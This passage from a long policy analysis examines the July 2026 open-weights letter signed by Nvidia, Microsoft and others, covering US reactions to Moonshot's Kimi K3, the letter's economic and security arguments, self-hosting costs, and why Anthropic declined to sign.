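Axios' sources disagreed about what would follow. One expected procurement rules, threats of Entity List additions and public pressure on companies that used Chinese models, rather than a formal ban. Another described a campaign to publicise the models' security weaknesses while the government encouraged American alternatives. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, had accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors.

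Officials then began to speak openly. On 22 July the White House accused Moonshot of building K3 by covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and Entity List additions. President Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), and Beijing called the threats "technological bullying". By the time the letter appeared, the US government had not announced a ban on Chinese models, sanctions on Moonshot or an order on hosting.

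On 23 July members of both parties introduced a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), that would exempt American companies from antitrust law when they share information about serious AI security risks, including distillation by Chinese firms, or when they agree to delay or limit an AI system to reduce such risks. They would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before making such an agreement. International Business Times' *U.S. Companies Claim China Is Using Their Tech To Build AI Models* (2026), drawing on NBC News, made the bill sound like another step towards restriction by reporting that it would target alleged Chinese copycats, but its text contains no penalties for Chinese developers and no ban on open-weight models.

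The power to make such agreements could still matter for open models. The bill covers limits on the "release, deployment, use" of AI, and its list of risks includes models that Chinese organisations develop or deploy in ways that seriously threaten national security. On a broad reading, several American cloud companies could agree to stop hosting K3 and claim the exemption. They would have to prove they acted in good faith and almost entirely for security reasons, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop them. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists Google among the bill's supporters, but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

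A separate bill introduced the same day, the AI Kill Switch Act, could have caused more trouble for American developers of open models. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models (Office of Representative Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Developers can't do that to downloaded copies, so a strict version of the rule might prevent them from publishing the weights of any model it covered. The sponsors were responding to the OpenAI incident, not to Kimi K3.

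Microsoft, Nvidia and the other original signatories published their letter the next day, 24 July, three days before the release of K3's weights. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, connects the letter with K3 and the talk of a crackdown that followed, and the dates support this. But they do not show when work on the letter began, and Microsoft may well have started collecting signatures from 25 organisations before 16 July.

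Shepard also notes that the letter mentions neither China nor Moonshot, although the restrictions under discussion were mainly about Chinese models. McGuire maintains that nobody in Washington was trying to ban open-weight models in general, but one of Axios' sources said that leading AI labs or their allies proposed such a ban to the administration every few months. In its own letter to the administration that month, the Little Tech Association, a new lobby group for startups, argued that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would cripple startups that depend on cheap open models.

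## What does the July 2026 letter argue?

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that open-weight models make AI cheaper, more competitive and easier for customers to control, and that banning them would be the wrong response to their risks. The evidence supports the claim about price for routine work, although most small customers would save more by using a cheap hosted model than by running one themselves. The letter opens by comparing open-weight models to open-source software, a comparison that works fairly well for economics but much less well for safety. Its central request, to avoid "premature restrictions", is vague enough that companies with quite different policies could sign the letter.

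### The argument in seven premises

The letter is three pages long and cites no studies. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In the 1980s, software companies generally guarded their code in the belief that progress depended on it. Open-source programmers published theirs, and their software now underlies most of the internet and many government systems. The United States faces a similar choice with AI.
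2. Open weights widen access. A startup, university or hospital can adapt an advanced model without training its own, and can save expensive frontier models for the problems that need them.
3. Open weights increase competition among model developers, and also among companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications. This lowers prices and spreads the gains from AI.
4. Customers gain control. They can keep their data, adapt the model, run it where they like and avoid depending on one supplier.
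5. Open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers cannot recall them and modified versions are hard to trace. Prohibition is still the wrong response, since defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' own.
6. Openness can improve security, because many more people can test a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards.
7. Relying on a few closed providers is dangerous in itself. Outsiders may not notice when a closed model fails, and a country with only a few providers has only a few points of failure.

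This argument is stronger against a total ban than against milder restrictions. If closed models can fail too, a country shouldn't rely on them alone, but it doesn't follow that developers should be free to publish any model without testing it, or cloud companies to host any model they like. A government could impose testing or hosting rules and still leave plenty of open models available, but the signatories discuss neither kind of rule.

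### What the signatories asked for

They make four requests of policymakers:

- Give startups and researchers more access to computing power.
- Invest in shared training assets, meaning datasets, tools and standard ways of evaluating models.
- Avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas".
- Use targeted legal and commercial measures against the unlawful copying of closed models, without sweeping limits on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

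The letter also asks that these measures "look at how strong application layers can expand sovereign use of AI". Application layers are the products that companies build on top of models. It is hard to tell what this request would require policymakers to do.

The computing power and shared assets the signatories ask for would presumably cost public money, but the signatories propose no budget and no agency to run the programmes. AI News observed that the letter contained no specific legislative or regulatory proposal.

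Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm among the original 25 signatories, had published a more detailed plan three months earlier. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (2026), Ramaswamy and Perault proposed a National AI Competitiveness Institute inside NIST, the federal standards agency, to offer startups and researchers affordable computing power, data and evaluation tools. They also suggested that federal agencies consider open models when buying software, and that the government require research grant recipients to publish data that isn't sensitive. The letter's first two requests look much like a less detailed version of this plan.

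### Do open weights widen access and competition?

Good evidence supports the claim about access, at least on price. In a study described by MIT Sloan, the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. They found that open models achieved about 90 per cent of closed models' performance when released and cost 87 per cent less to run, yet handled only about 20 per cent of the tokens. They estimated that an ideal reallocation of work to open models would cut average spending by more than 70 per cent and save the world economy about $25 billion a year.

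Some of that $25 billion probably pays for things that a downloaded model doesn't include. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, points out that customers buy a service that combines the model with software that lets it use tools, search systems that supply current information, servers, and contractual promises about security and support. A hospital could save 87 per cent on tokens and then spend the savings on replacing the other parts of the service. Customers who have built their work around one provider's tools also face the cost of moving.

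Nagle and Yue's data come from mid-2025, and OpenRouter's users have since moved a long way towards open models. Taboga estimates that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI processed 62 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 but only 23 per cent in July. Their use still nearly tripled, from 4.6 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens a week, because total use grew so fast. He also cites the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Customers can evidently overcome switching costs when the price difference is large enough.

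The signatories' advice to match "the right model to the right job" also has some support. *The Price of Progress* (2025) compares models' running costs with their error rates on a test of difficult science questions. Open models gave the best results at low and moderate cost, while closed models mostly had the lowest error rates. A company with mostly easy work and some hard work would therefore benefit from using both.

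But open weights do not guarantee a low price. Kimi K3 produced about twice as many tokens as the median model on a standard set of tests, which offset part of the savings from its lower price per token. Taboga reports that running the tests cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $712 with GLM-5.2, another open-weight model. K3 was also the slowest of the six models he compared.

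The evidence on competition is more mixed. Taboga found that between 15 and 17 July, shares in Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, fell by 35 per cent, and those in MiniMax, another Chinese developer, fell by 17 per cent. Futures linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, which had not yet listed their shares, fell by 2 and 5 per cent. If K3 had mainly threatened the leading closed developers, their valuations should have fallen most. However, Taboga warns that other news moved markets that week and that the futures are a poor measure, so these figures cannot isolate K3's effect.

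Taboga thinks open weights move profits around the industry without eliminating them. Developers that sell little besides a model lose out, while companies that own data centres, distribution or customer relationships can do well. The letter's signatories say competition keeps AI's gains "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". If Taboga is right, the gains could end up with a few large cloud companies and chipmakers, some of which signed the letter.

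Competition may also have a drawback that the letter omits. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* summarises work by Xu and colleagues on what happens when rivals learn from a developer's open model. The rivals benefit, but this can reduce investment and leave society worse off overall. The signatories do not explain who would pay for the next open frontier model if competitors could immediately sell access to it.

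Customer control is the easiest economic premise to defend. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* goes further than the letter, arguing that open weights are the only way a user can truly own an AI. Anthropic's customers had learned in June that a hosted model could disappear suddenly. But ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* notes that an organisation running its own model becomes responsible for patching, monitoring and responding to incidents. Such an organisation also has no supplier to hold liable when something goes wrong, which Taboga thinks matters a great deal to banks, hospitals and public bodies.

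### When does self-hosting save money?

Suppose a hospital wants to summarise short patient notes and is choosing between its own copy of an open-weight model and a hosted service. The example rests on these assumptions:

- Each note is 512 tokens long and each summary 256.
- The hospital rents one Nvidia H100 chip around the clock for $3 an hour, or $2,190 for a month of 730 hours. In *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), EconoTimes gave two measures of the rental price in October, $2.74 and $3.53.
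- It runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, which does this job as well as the alternatives.
- A premium hosted model costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the prices Moonshot set for K3. Each summary then costs about $0.0054.
- A budget hosted model costs $0.60 per million tokens of either kind, or about $0.0005 per summary.
- Staff time is free.

| Summaries per month | Self-hosting | Premium hosted model | Budget hosted model |
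|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $2,190 | $269 | $23 |
| 500,000 | $2,190 | $2,688 | $230 |
| 5,000,000 | $2,190 | $26,880 | $2,304 |

The break-even point is the monthly rent divided by the hosted price of one summary. Self-hosting is cheaper than the premium model above about 407,000 summaries a month, and cheaper than the budget model above about 4.8 million. One chip could handle either volume, since 5 million summaries a month is about two a second. In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026), Patil ran the same model on an H100, with notes and summaries of these lengths, and got quick responses at ten requests a second.

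Volume matters so much because the hospital pays for the chip even when no one is using it. Patil assumed a higher rent of $6.98 an hour and found that a million output tokens cost $7.60 at one request a second but $0.37 at 25 requests a second. Organisations that buy their hardware have the same problem. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) estimates that a small business processing a million tokens a day would need about 24 years to recover the price of a high-end consumer graphics card. At 30 million tokens a day, it would need less than ten months.

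Staff time affects the result more than chip prices do. If maintaining the system takes $10,000 of an engineer's time each month, the break-even point rises to about 2.3 million summaries against the premium model and 26 million against the budget one, volumes that few hospitals reach.

*Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues, 2026) is more pessimistic about renting a single chip. It puts the break-even point against a service charging $0.60 per million tokens at 3.7 billion tokens a month, close to the figure in this example. But it estimates that the chip tested, an older Nvidia A100, could produce only 288 million. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the paper's own measurements, in which 200 simultaneous users each received more than 20 tokens a second. At that rate, the chip would produce several billion tokens a month.

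For a model as large as K3, Moonshot recommended at least 64 linked chips, which would cost about $140,000 a month at $3 an hour each. For the same money, the hospital could buy 26 million summaries at Moonshot's prices.

Most small customers would therefore save money on open weights without downloading them. The budget service in the example could be a cloud company running Llama. Taboga notes that after DeepSeek published R1's weights in 2025, the cost of renting chips limited what anyone could charge for using it, because no single company controlled the supply. The signatories present low prices and customer control as two benefits of open weights, but a small hospital often has to choose between them, because keeping its records in the building costs more than sending them to somebody else's server.

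### How far does the software analogy hold?

Anyone can copy open-source software or open weights at almost no cost, adapt them and keep using them if the original supplier disappears. Taboga finds the history of open-source software encouraging for both sides of the industry. Commercial software survived the spread of free software, because many customers still wanted support and a finished product, and cheap components helped the whole market grow. Microsoft was once hostile to Linux, the open-source operating system, but later supported it on its own cloud.

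The security half of the analogy is weaker. Ramaswamy and Perault quote an open-source maxim, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". A programmer who finds a fault in source code can usually trace it to particular lines, see why they are wrong and propose a correction. K3's weights are 2.8 trillion numbers, and no line among them contains the instruction to write malicious code or refuse to. Researchers have learned something from studying the numbers, but they mostly find faults by running the model and watching what it does. The letter describes open-weight models as ones that anyone can "inspect", which is true in a much more limited sense than it is for software.

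Open weights still help researchers. Someone with the weights can run as many tests as they can afford, fine-tune the model and look at its internal workings without the developer's permission. But a developer could give outsiders some of the same access to a closed model.

Repairs also work differently for open-weight models than for open-source software. When the maintainers of an open-source program fix a security hole, they publish a new version and users install it. Old copies stay in circulation, as old weights do, but users have good reason to update because the hole puts them at risk. A model that helps people break into computer systems mainly endangers others, so an attacker who has downloaded it has no reason to replace it with a safer version. Publishing a safer version therefore doesn't protect anyone from that attacker.

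Open-source software and open-weight models are also developed differently. Ramaswamy and Perault give the example of Home Assistant, which began as one programmer's script for controlling his lights. Other people added to it, and millions eventually installed it. K3 did not grow this way, and volunteers cannot improve it by sending Moonshot changes to its weights. Taboga likewise describes open-weight models as products of expensive training runs that companies publish for strategic reasons. People can fine-tune these models, as they have done with Qwen many thousands of times, but they depend on a company to release the next generation. The "shared foundation of knowledge" that the signatories attribute to open source is smaller when developers keep their training data and methods private.

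Finally, the letter's "similar choice" is only loosely similar to the one it describes in the 1980s. The obstacle to open source in that account was a belief about how companies should manage their code, and the letter doesn't present the government as a threat. Fortune's launch-day article, Lichtenberg's *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (2026), presents the letter as a warning to Washington against over-restricting AI, "the way some feared for open-source software in the 1980s", but the letter doesn't mention that fear. The March 2024 letter had a closer precedent in the American export controls on encryption, which were a government restriction on software.

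### What the letter leaves out

The letter warns about driving innovation "overseas" and never mentions China, but reporters did. The summary above Chow's *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (2026), in the South China Morning Post, describes the signatories as urging policymakers not to drive more users to Chinese AI systems.

This omission hides a conflict between two of the signatories' aims. Cheap access is a reason to let American companies use any open model, including Chinese ones, but American leadership is a reason to prefer that they use American models. A startup that builds on Qwen gets cheaper AI and also helps to make Alibaba's model a standard. Ramaswamy and Perault address this directly, writing that 80 per cent of developers building with open-source tools use Chinese ones and calling the situation troubling. The July 2026 letter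 does not make clear whether its signatories would object to a ban on K3 that did not restrict American open models.

The letter does not name any bill either, including the AI Kill Switch Act, which members of Congress had introduced the day before. Ramaswamy and Perault warn against "bans in disguise", their term for rules that developers of open models cannot obey, such as a duty to revoke an irrevocable licence. The Act's shutdown requirement seems to be such a rule. The signatories might well agree, but the letter does not say what counts as a restriction.

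The letter also doesn't specify a level of capability at which its signatories would accept a limit. A signatory could accept a limit on models that can design a biological weapon, or reject every limit, without contradicting the text. The idea of setting thresholds was familiar, since the NTIA had recommended in 2024 that the government set them for particular dangers. It was also becoming urgent. Astral Codex Ten wrote in August that the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year.

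The letter also does not address testing before release. The signatories approve of "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation" and of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. But they describe these as things that openness makes possible, which suggests testing by outsiders after publication. They do not say whether a developer should test a model first, or who should decide what happens if it fails. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that developers make this decision on their own judgment, without shared standards. The better evaluation frameworks that the signatories want could supply the tests, but a government would still need to decide whether a bad result can stop a release.

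### How "premature" holds the coalition together

The word "premature" implies that a later restriction might be reasonable, but the letter doesn't specify a date, event or kind of evidence that would make one reasonable. Someone who thinks the government should never restrict open weights can sign, because to them every restriction is premature, and so can someone who expects to support limits in two years. The rest of the phrase allows a supporter of a narrow rule to sign too, since they can argue that the rule would neither stifle competition nor drive innovation overseas.

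The signatories' published positions suggest that they did use this room to differ. Ramaswamy and Perault advised present and future policymakers to "ban the bans". OpenAI, by contrast, had warned Washington about the risks of strong Chinese open models, according to Lichtenberg. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* (2026) goes further and says that OpenAI and Anthropic both made a security case for restricting such models. OpenAI signed soon after that article appeared. It need not have changed its mind, because a company can think it too early to ban all open weights and still want to restrict Chinese ones now.

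In a less accommodating sentence, the signatories write that "the right response to this risk is not to prohibit open weights", and they don't suggest that the answer might change later. A company that foresaw a general prohibition would have found that harder to sign. The letter therefore commits its signatories to opposing a complete ban but leaves them free to disagree about almost any milder measure. The list of names shows that a large part of the industry dislikes the idea of a hasty ban, but not how many of these companies would oppose compulsory testing for the most capable models.

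### Did later signatories endorse the same words?

The copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* that Microsoft hosted in August has the same body text as the launch version, except that "Open-weight models" became "Open weight models" in the second paragraph. Both versions refer to competition "across cloud chips, applications, and services", which seems to be missing a comma after "cloud". The date remained 24 July, while the list of signatories grew from 25 names to more than 270.

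OpenAI and Google signed the letter within about a day of its publication, and ComplexDiscovery counted 77 names on 28 July. Neither company got the wording changed, and no reservations appear beside any signatory's name. Companies that signed after 27 July could have read Anthropic's reply, in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The letter still contained no position on such testing.

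## Who signed, who stayed out, and what did they stand to gain?

The July 2026 letter had 25 signatories when it appeared on 24 July and more than 270 by 3 August. OpenAI, Google and Amazon were absent at launch but signed within nine days, while Anthropic publicly declined. Most signatories stood to gain from cheap, widely available models, and Nvidia had one of the clearest interests. Financial interest explains much less of the split among sellers of closed models, because OpenAI and Anthropic make money in much the same way but only OpenAI signed.

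### How the list grew

None of the original 25 signatories depended mainly on selling access to its own closed frontier model, so most had little to lose by signing. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* (2026) lists five model developers among them (Meta, Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Arcee AI and Reflection) and says all five already published weights. The rest included hardware makers such as Nvidia and Dell, software companies such as Box and ServiceNow, three investors, and two open-source organisations, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation.

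The Next Web named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the big absentees on launch day, but its list was soon out of date. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), datelined the same Friday, counted 32 signatories, including OpenAI, Cisco and GitHub. By Saturday night in the United States there were 50, and *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, listed Google, AMD and Cloudflare among the newcomers. Cohere, a Canadian developer, announced that it had signed the same day, according to *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (2026).

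| Date (US time) | Signatories | Notable names by then | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July, at launch | 25 | Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta | *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* |
| 24 July, later | 32 | OpenAI, Cisco, GitHub | Xinhua |
| 25 July | 50 | Google, AMD, Cloudflare | IT之家 |
| 28 July | 77 | | ComplexDiscovery |
| 2 August | 235 | Amazon | Willison |
| 3 August | More than 270 | SpaceX | *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* |

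About seven in ten of the final signatories appeared on the list after ComplexDiscovery's count of 28 July, when Anthropic had already published its reply. Some may have applied earlier, since Microsoft could have been adding names in batches. Each organisation counts once, so a small startup adds as much to the total as Amazon does. Microsoft has since stopped adding signatories.

### What the late signatories said

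OpenAI's leaders spoke favourably of open models before the company signed. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, clearly implied to journalists on 23 July that he opposed a ban on Chinese models. He said that OpenAI believed in access and that "having more models is a good thing". The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was "glad to see" the support for open models. *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发* (杨) reports that he wanted the United States to win in both open-source and proprietary AI.

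Neither man explained why OpenAI was missing at launch or what had changed by the end of the day. The company made little fuss about signing, as reflected in the title of TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026). OpenAI may have needed a few more hours to approve the text, or the reaction to its absence may have prompted it to sign. Its public remarks fit both explanations.

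Benzinga's *Sundar Pichai Backs Jensen Huang's Open-Weight AI Push as OpenAI Joins Letter* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, publicly endorsed the campaign. TechRadar found Google's initial absence hard to interpret, since the company regularly releases open models. Pichai does not seem to have explained the delay.

Amazon signed later, between early on 27 July, when Benzinga still listed it as absent, and 2 August, when Willison named it as a signatory. It does not appear to have commented publicly on its absence or its signature. While Amazon was absent, IT之家 relayed Forbes's explanation that it was Anthropic's largest investor. Amazon still held that stake when it signed, so at most the investment delayed its signature.

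Elon Musk reposted Jensen Huang's message on launch day and gave it his "full support". His company SpaceX had not signed by then, but it is on the final list. xAI, which Musk founded to build the Grok models, is not listed under its own name, and early reports called it a holdout. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* names "SpaceXAI" as a founding member of a separate alliance that Nvidia launched on 27 July, which suggests that xAI had become part of SpaceX. If so, SpaceX's signature also covers xAI, and three sellers of closed frontier models eventually signed the letter.

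### Who was missing at the end

Anthropic is the only absent company known to have refused to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban on open models but disputed some of the letter's claims about safety. Apple, Oracle, Salesforce and Thinking Machines are also missing from the final list, and none is known to have given a reason.

These four did not necessarily oppose the letter. Thinking Machines was a founding member of Nvidia's new group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, which asks regulators to support open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". It had also used a Chinese open-weight model to help train one of its own. The Allen Institute for AI, which signed the March 2024 letter, is also absent from the 2026 one. An organisation may be absent because nobody asked it, its lawyers were slow or it avoids joint letters. Any organisation that decided after Microsoft closed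 the list could no longer join.

### What did each group stand to gain?

According to Axios, how a company makes money "can help predict its position on open-weight AI". Most groups of signatories stood to gain from open weights, though nearly all of them also had something to lose.

| Group | Examples on the final list | Likely gain | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and hardware makers | Nvidia, AMD, Dell | More organisations buy hardware to run models | Closed labs, which are large customers, may earn less and buy less |
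| Cloud companies | Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave | They can rent out computing for models they did not pay to train | Some also profit from closed models |
| Application firms | Replit, Box, DoorDash | Lower costs and more freedom to customise | Rivals get the same cheap models |
| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Cheaper AI for the startups they back | Any shares they hold in closed-model developers may lose value |
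| Open-model developers | Meta, Mistral, Cohere | Freedom to keep publishing weights | Strong Chinese competitors stay on the market |
| Closed-model sellers | OpenAI, Google, SpaceX | Less government control over what they release | Cheaper competition |

Nvidia seems likely to gain from open models, since every additional model needs chips to run on. Shepard likewise says that worldwide adoption would raise chip sales. But open models are popular partly because they are cheap, and customers who spend less on AI may also pay for less computing.

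Suppose a company pays $1 million a year for a closed model, and the seller spends $400,000 of that on computing. (Both figures are invented.) If the company moves the same work to an open model and saves 87 per cent, Nagle and Yue's estimate of the average saving, it pays a hosting company $130,000. Even if the host spends 80 per cent of that on computing, spending on computing falls to $104,000. The company would have to give the open model nearly four times as much work to bring that spending back to $400,000.

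Growth on that scale is quite possible. Taboga's figures for OpenRouter imply that total use of the marketplace rose nearly eightfold between January and July 2026. OpenRouter's customers are unusually sensitive to price, and some models need much less computing per token than others, so the figure can't be applied to the whole market. Still, given that growth, Nvidia seems to have good reason to bet on cheap models.

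Nvidia also has a reason to want more customers. Forlini points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both buy a lot of its chips but are trying to reduce their dependence on it, partly by developing their own. If thousands of companies run open models, losing those two buyers would hurt Nvidia less. But Nvidia doesn't need closed developers to fail. That same week it invested $5 billion in Safe Superintelligence, a secretive AI company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist. Huang posted on launch day that the world needs both open and closed frontier models.

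Cloud companies earn money by renting out servers, whoever made the models running on them. Amazon has other interests too. It makes its own Nova models and is a large investor in Anthropic. Business Wire's *OpenAI and Amazon Announce Strategic Partnership* also describes Amazon's plans to offer OpenAI's models to its cloud customers. A rule against hosting Chinese models would take away part of Amazon's business but might increase the value of its Anthropic shares. It is hard to tell from the outside which effect would be larger.

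Application firms were the most open about money. Michele Catasta, president of Replit, which sells AI tools for building software, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" and that everyone in the industry would welcome it. He also said a ban would set "an awful precedent". Replit had already tested Kimi K3 and found it "pretty exceptional" at design.

Open-model developers need the freedom to publish, but some might gain from a ban on Chinese models alone. Nvidia's open model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, scored 47.7 on Artificial Analysis' general index, according to Tom's Hardware, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 53.9. Without the Chinese models, American customers who wanted open weights would have fewer strong alternatives to Nemotron.

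Some developers also give weights away to promote their other products. Cohere mainly serves large organisations, with a product called North. Its co-founder Nick Frosst said that without control by users, AI would be "just another piece of tech oligarchy control". He has also said that publishing weights helps get Cohere's models into ordinary users' hands. Principle and commercial interest are compatible, and many other signatories probably have both motives. Mozilla and EleutherAI had supported open models in 2024, long before Kimi K3 put any company's sales at risk.

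### Did the closed labs want their competitors banned?

The accusation that closed labs were using safety to protect their profits had circulated for a week before the letter appeared. On 17 July Dean Ball, OpenAI's recently hired "Head of Strategic Futures", posted a long comment on Kimi K3. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) later reported that an OpenAI executive had warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology.

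Ball did use those words, but Semafor's paraphrase changes what they referred to. Dellinger (2026), in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*, quotes more of the post. The hellscape was a future in which the state provides AI as a public good, which Ball called "full AI communism". He expected open weights to lead there because they discourage capital spending on AI. If anyone can download a strong model for free, investors are less likely to recover the cost of the next one. Private investors would therefore stop funding AI, and the government would have to take over.

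The argument's weak step is its assumption that a model has to pay for itself. Nvidia can fund open models from chip sales, and Meta can fund them from advertising. Nvidia's support for open weights also implies that it doesn't expect them to reduce spending on data centres, since it would be one of the biggest losers if they did. Ball and Huang therefore cannot both be right about where the money will go.

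Ball did not call for a ban in the passages Dellinger quotes. He wrote that he "might be fine" with open release of models as risky as K3. But he also described how the administration could discourage the use of Chinese models without a formal ban, by warning that they might contain backdoors (hidden ways in for an attacker). This would "create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off". Dellinger reads the passage as advice to the government. It can also be read as a prediction, and Ball had said he expected the administration to see Chinese models as a threat.

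David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, responded that weekend. He wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". He called them a duopoly in revenue from AI models, presumably meaning OpenAI and Anthropic. He was accusing them of regulatory capture, in which established companies use regulation to keep rivals out of the market.

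*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that Sacks made a more specific case against Anthropic on the *All-In* podcast. He said that calling Chinese open models tainted by intellectual property theft before anyone had proved it would scare American developers away from building on them. A developer who downloads a model and runs it on American machines sends no data to China. Sacks said that after further training on the developer's own data, it is no longer really a Chinese model. He gave Cursor and Thinking Machines as examples and concluded that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition".

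Dellinger cites a New York Times report that Sacks held nearly 500 stakes in companies with ties to AI, and argues that Sacks cares more about stopping regulation than about open source. Sacks's interests are a reason to check his claim against other evidence, but they don't make it false.

OpenAI's response was indirect. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), published two days before the letter, a spokesperson said that progress in Chinese open models was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly and manage their risks. OpenAI had not explained how this would work. Open developers could still publish under a light testing requirement, but an expensive one might drive out small developers and benefit OpenAI. Signing the letter was a clearer answer, though it left OpenAI free to support restrictions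 on Chinese models.

Anthropic, for its part, said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

The public evidence supports part of Sacks's charge. Both labs warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and both stood to gain if Washington acted on the warnings. But a company that sincerely believed the models were dangerous would have given the same warnings and stood to gain just as much. Whether a lab supports rules that would hurt its own business is better evidence of its motives.

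A dispute in Massachusetts provides a small test of this kind. Axios reports that Anthropic endorsed a version of a state AI safety bill that required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports on the results. The state's attorney general could sue companies that did not comply. On 21 July OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions. Anthropic was willing to accept heavier obligations than OpenAI was, which is hard to explain if Anthropic cared only about its own costs. This doesn't rule out self-interest, since a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford regular testing more easily than a startup can.

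### Why did the closed-model sellers split?

On launch day, the three big companies missing from the list of signatories were the three that The Next Web considered most likely to gain from a crackdown, which made the economic explanation look very strong. Two of them had signed about a day later.

Google is the easier of the two to explain. Besides its closed models, it publishes open ones, runs a cloud business and earns a huge income from advertising. It could lose some sales of its closed models and still profit from wider use of AI.

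OpenAI's position is much harder to explain, because the company resembles Anthropic in most ways that should matter. Both mainly sell access to closed models, and both were preparing to go public. Axios notes that if open models win, AI could become more like a commodity, which would squeeze both companies' profit margins just as investors were examining them.

Forlini suggests that OpenAI was worried about the government deciding which models companies may offer. Brockman had told her that OpenAI worked "very closely with the government" before it released GPT-5.6 Sol, and such checks take time and money. This worry may well have influenced OpenAI, but Anthropic had more reason to fear government interference, since the Commerce Department's order had taken two of its models off the market in June. If that fear determined who signed, Anthropic should have been at least as keen to sign as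 OpenAI.

OpenAI has published open-weight models, while Anthropic has not. OpenAI released its models in August 2025, after Altman had conceded that the company might have been on the "wrong side of history" in keeping its work closed, according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (2025). A company that publishes weights has something to lose from restrictions on them. Google fits the same pattern. Three companies are too few to prove much, though, and Anthropic's views on safety could explain both why it keeps its weights private and why it did not sign.

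Signing also did not require OpenAI or Google to give up any policy they were promoting. Ten days before the letter, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body under federal oversight to test frontier models before release, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). The reviews would be voluntary at first but could later become binding. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs called for tools to slow AI development if it began to escape human control. Altman said OpenAI researchers had helped shape that petition, and Axios described him as "trying to occupy both sides of the divide". The July 2026 letter praises testing but takes no position on making it compulsory or on an emergency slowdown, so Altman could support all of these positions at once.

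Amodei also signed the employees' petition and opposed a ban on open weights. His views on both were close to Altman's, so Anthropic could have signed the letter on much the same terms as OpenAI. But the letter also claims that openness helps defenders and makes safeguards easier to develop, and Amodei thought the opposite was at least as likely.

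## Why did Anthropic decline to sign?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed with most of the July 2026 letter's economic argument but rejected two of its claims about safety. He explained this on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models*, a statement on Anthropic's website. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir's Karp* that Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which had signed the letter, had criticised Anthropic.

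The two safety claims are the only parts of the letter that Amodei disputes, though he never writes outright that they were the reason Anthropic didn't sign. No signatory had attached a reservation to its name, so signing would have looked like endorsing both claims. When Axios asked Anthropic for comment for *Anthropic's lonely island*, the company referred to his statement.

### Which of the letter's claims did he reject?

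| Claim in the letter | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Open weights widen access to the AI economy | Agrees |
| They strengthen competition | Agrees, "at least for some use cases" |
| They give customers greater control | Agrees |
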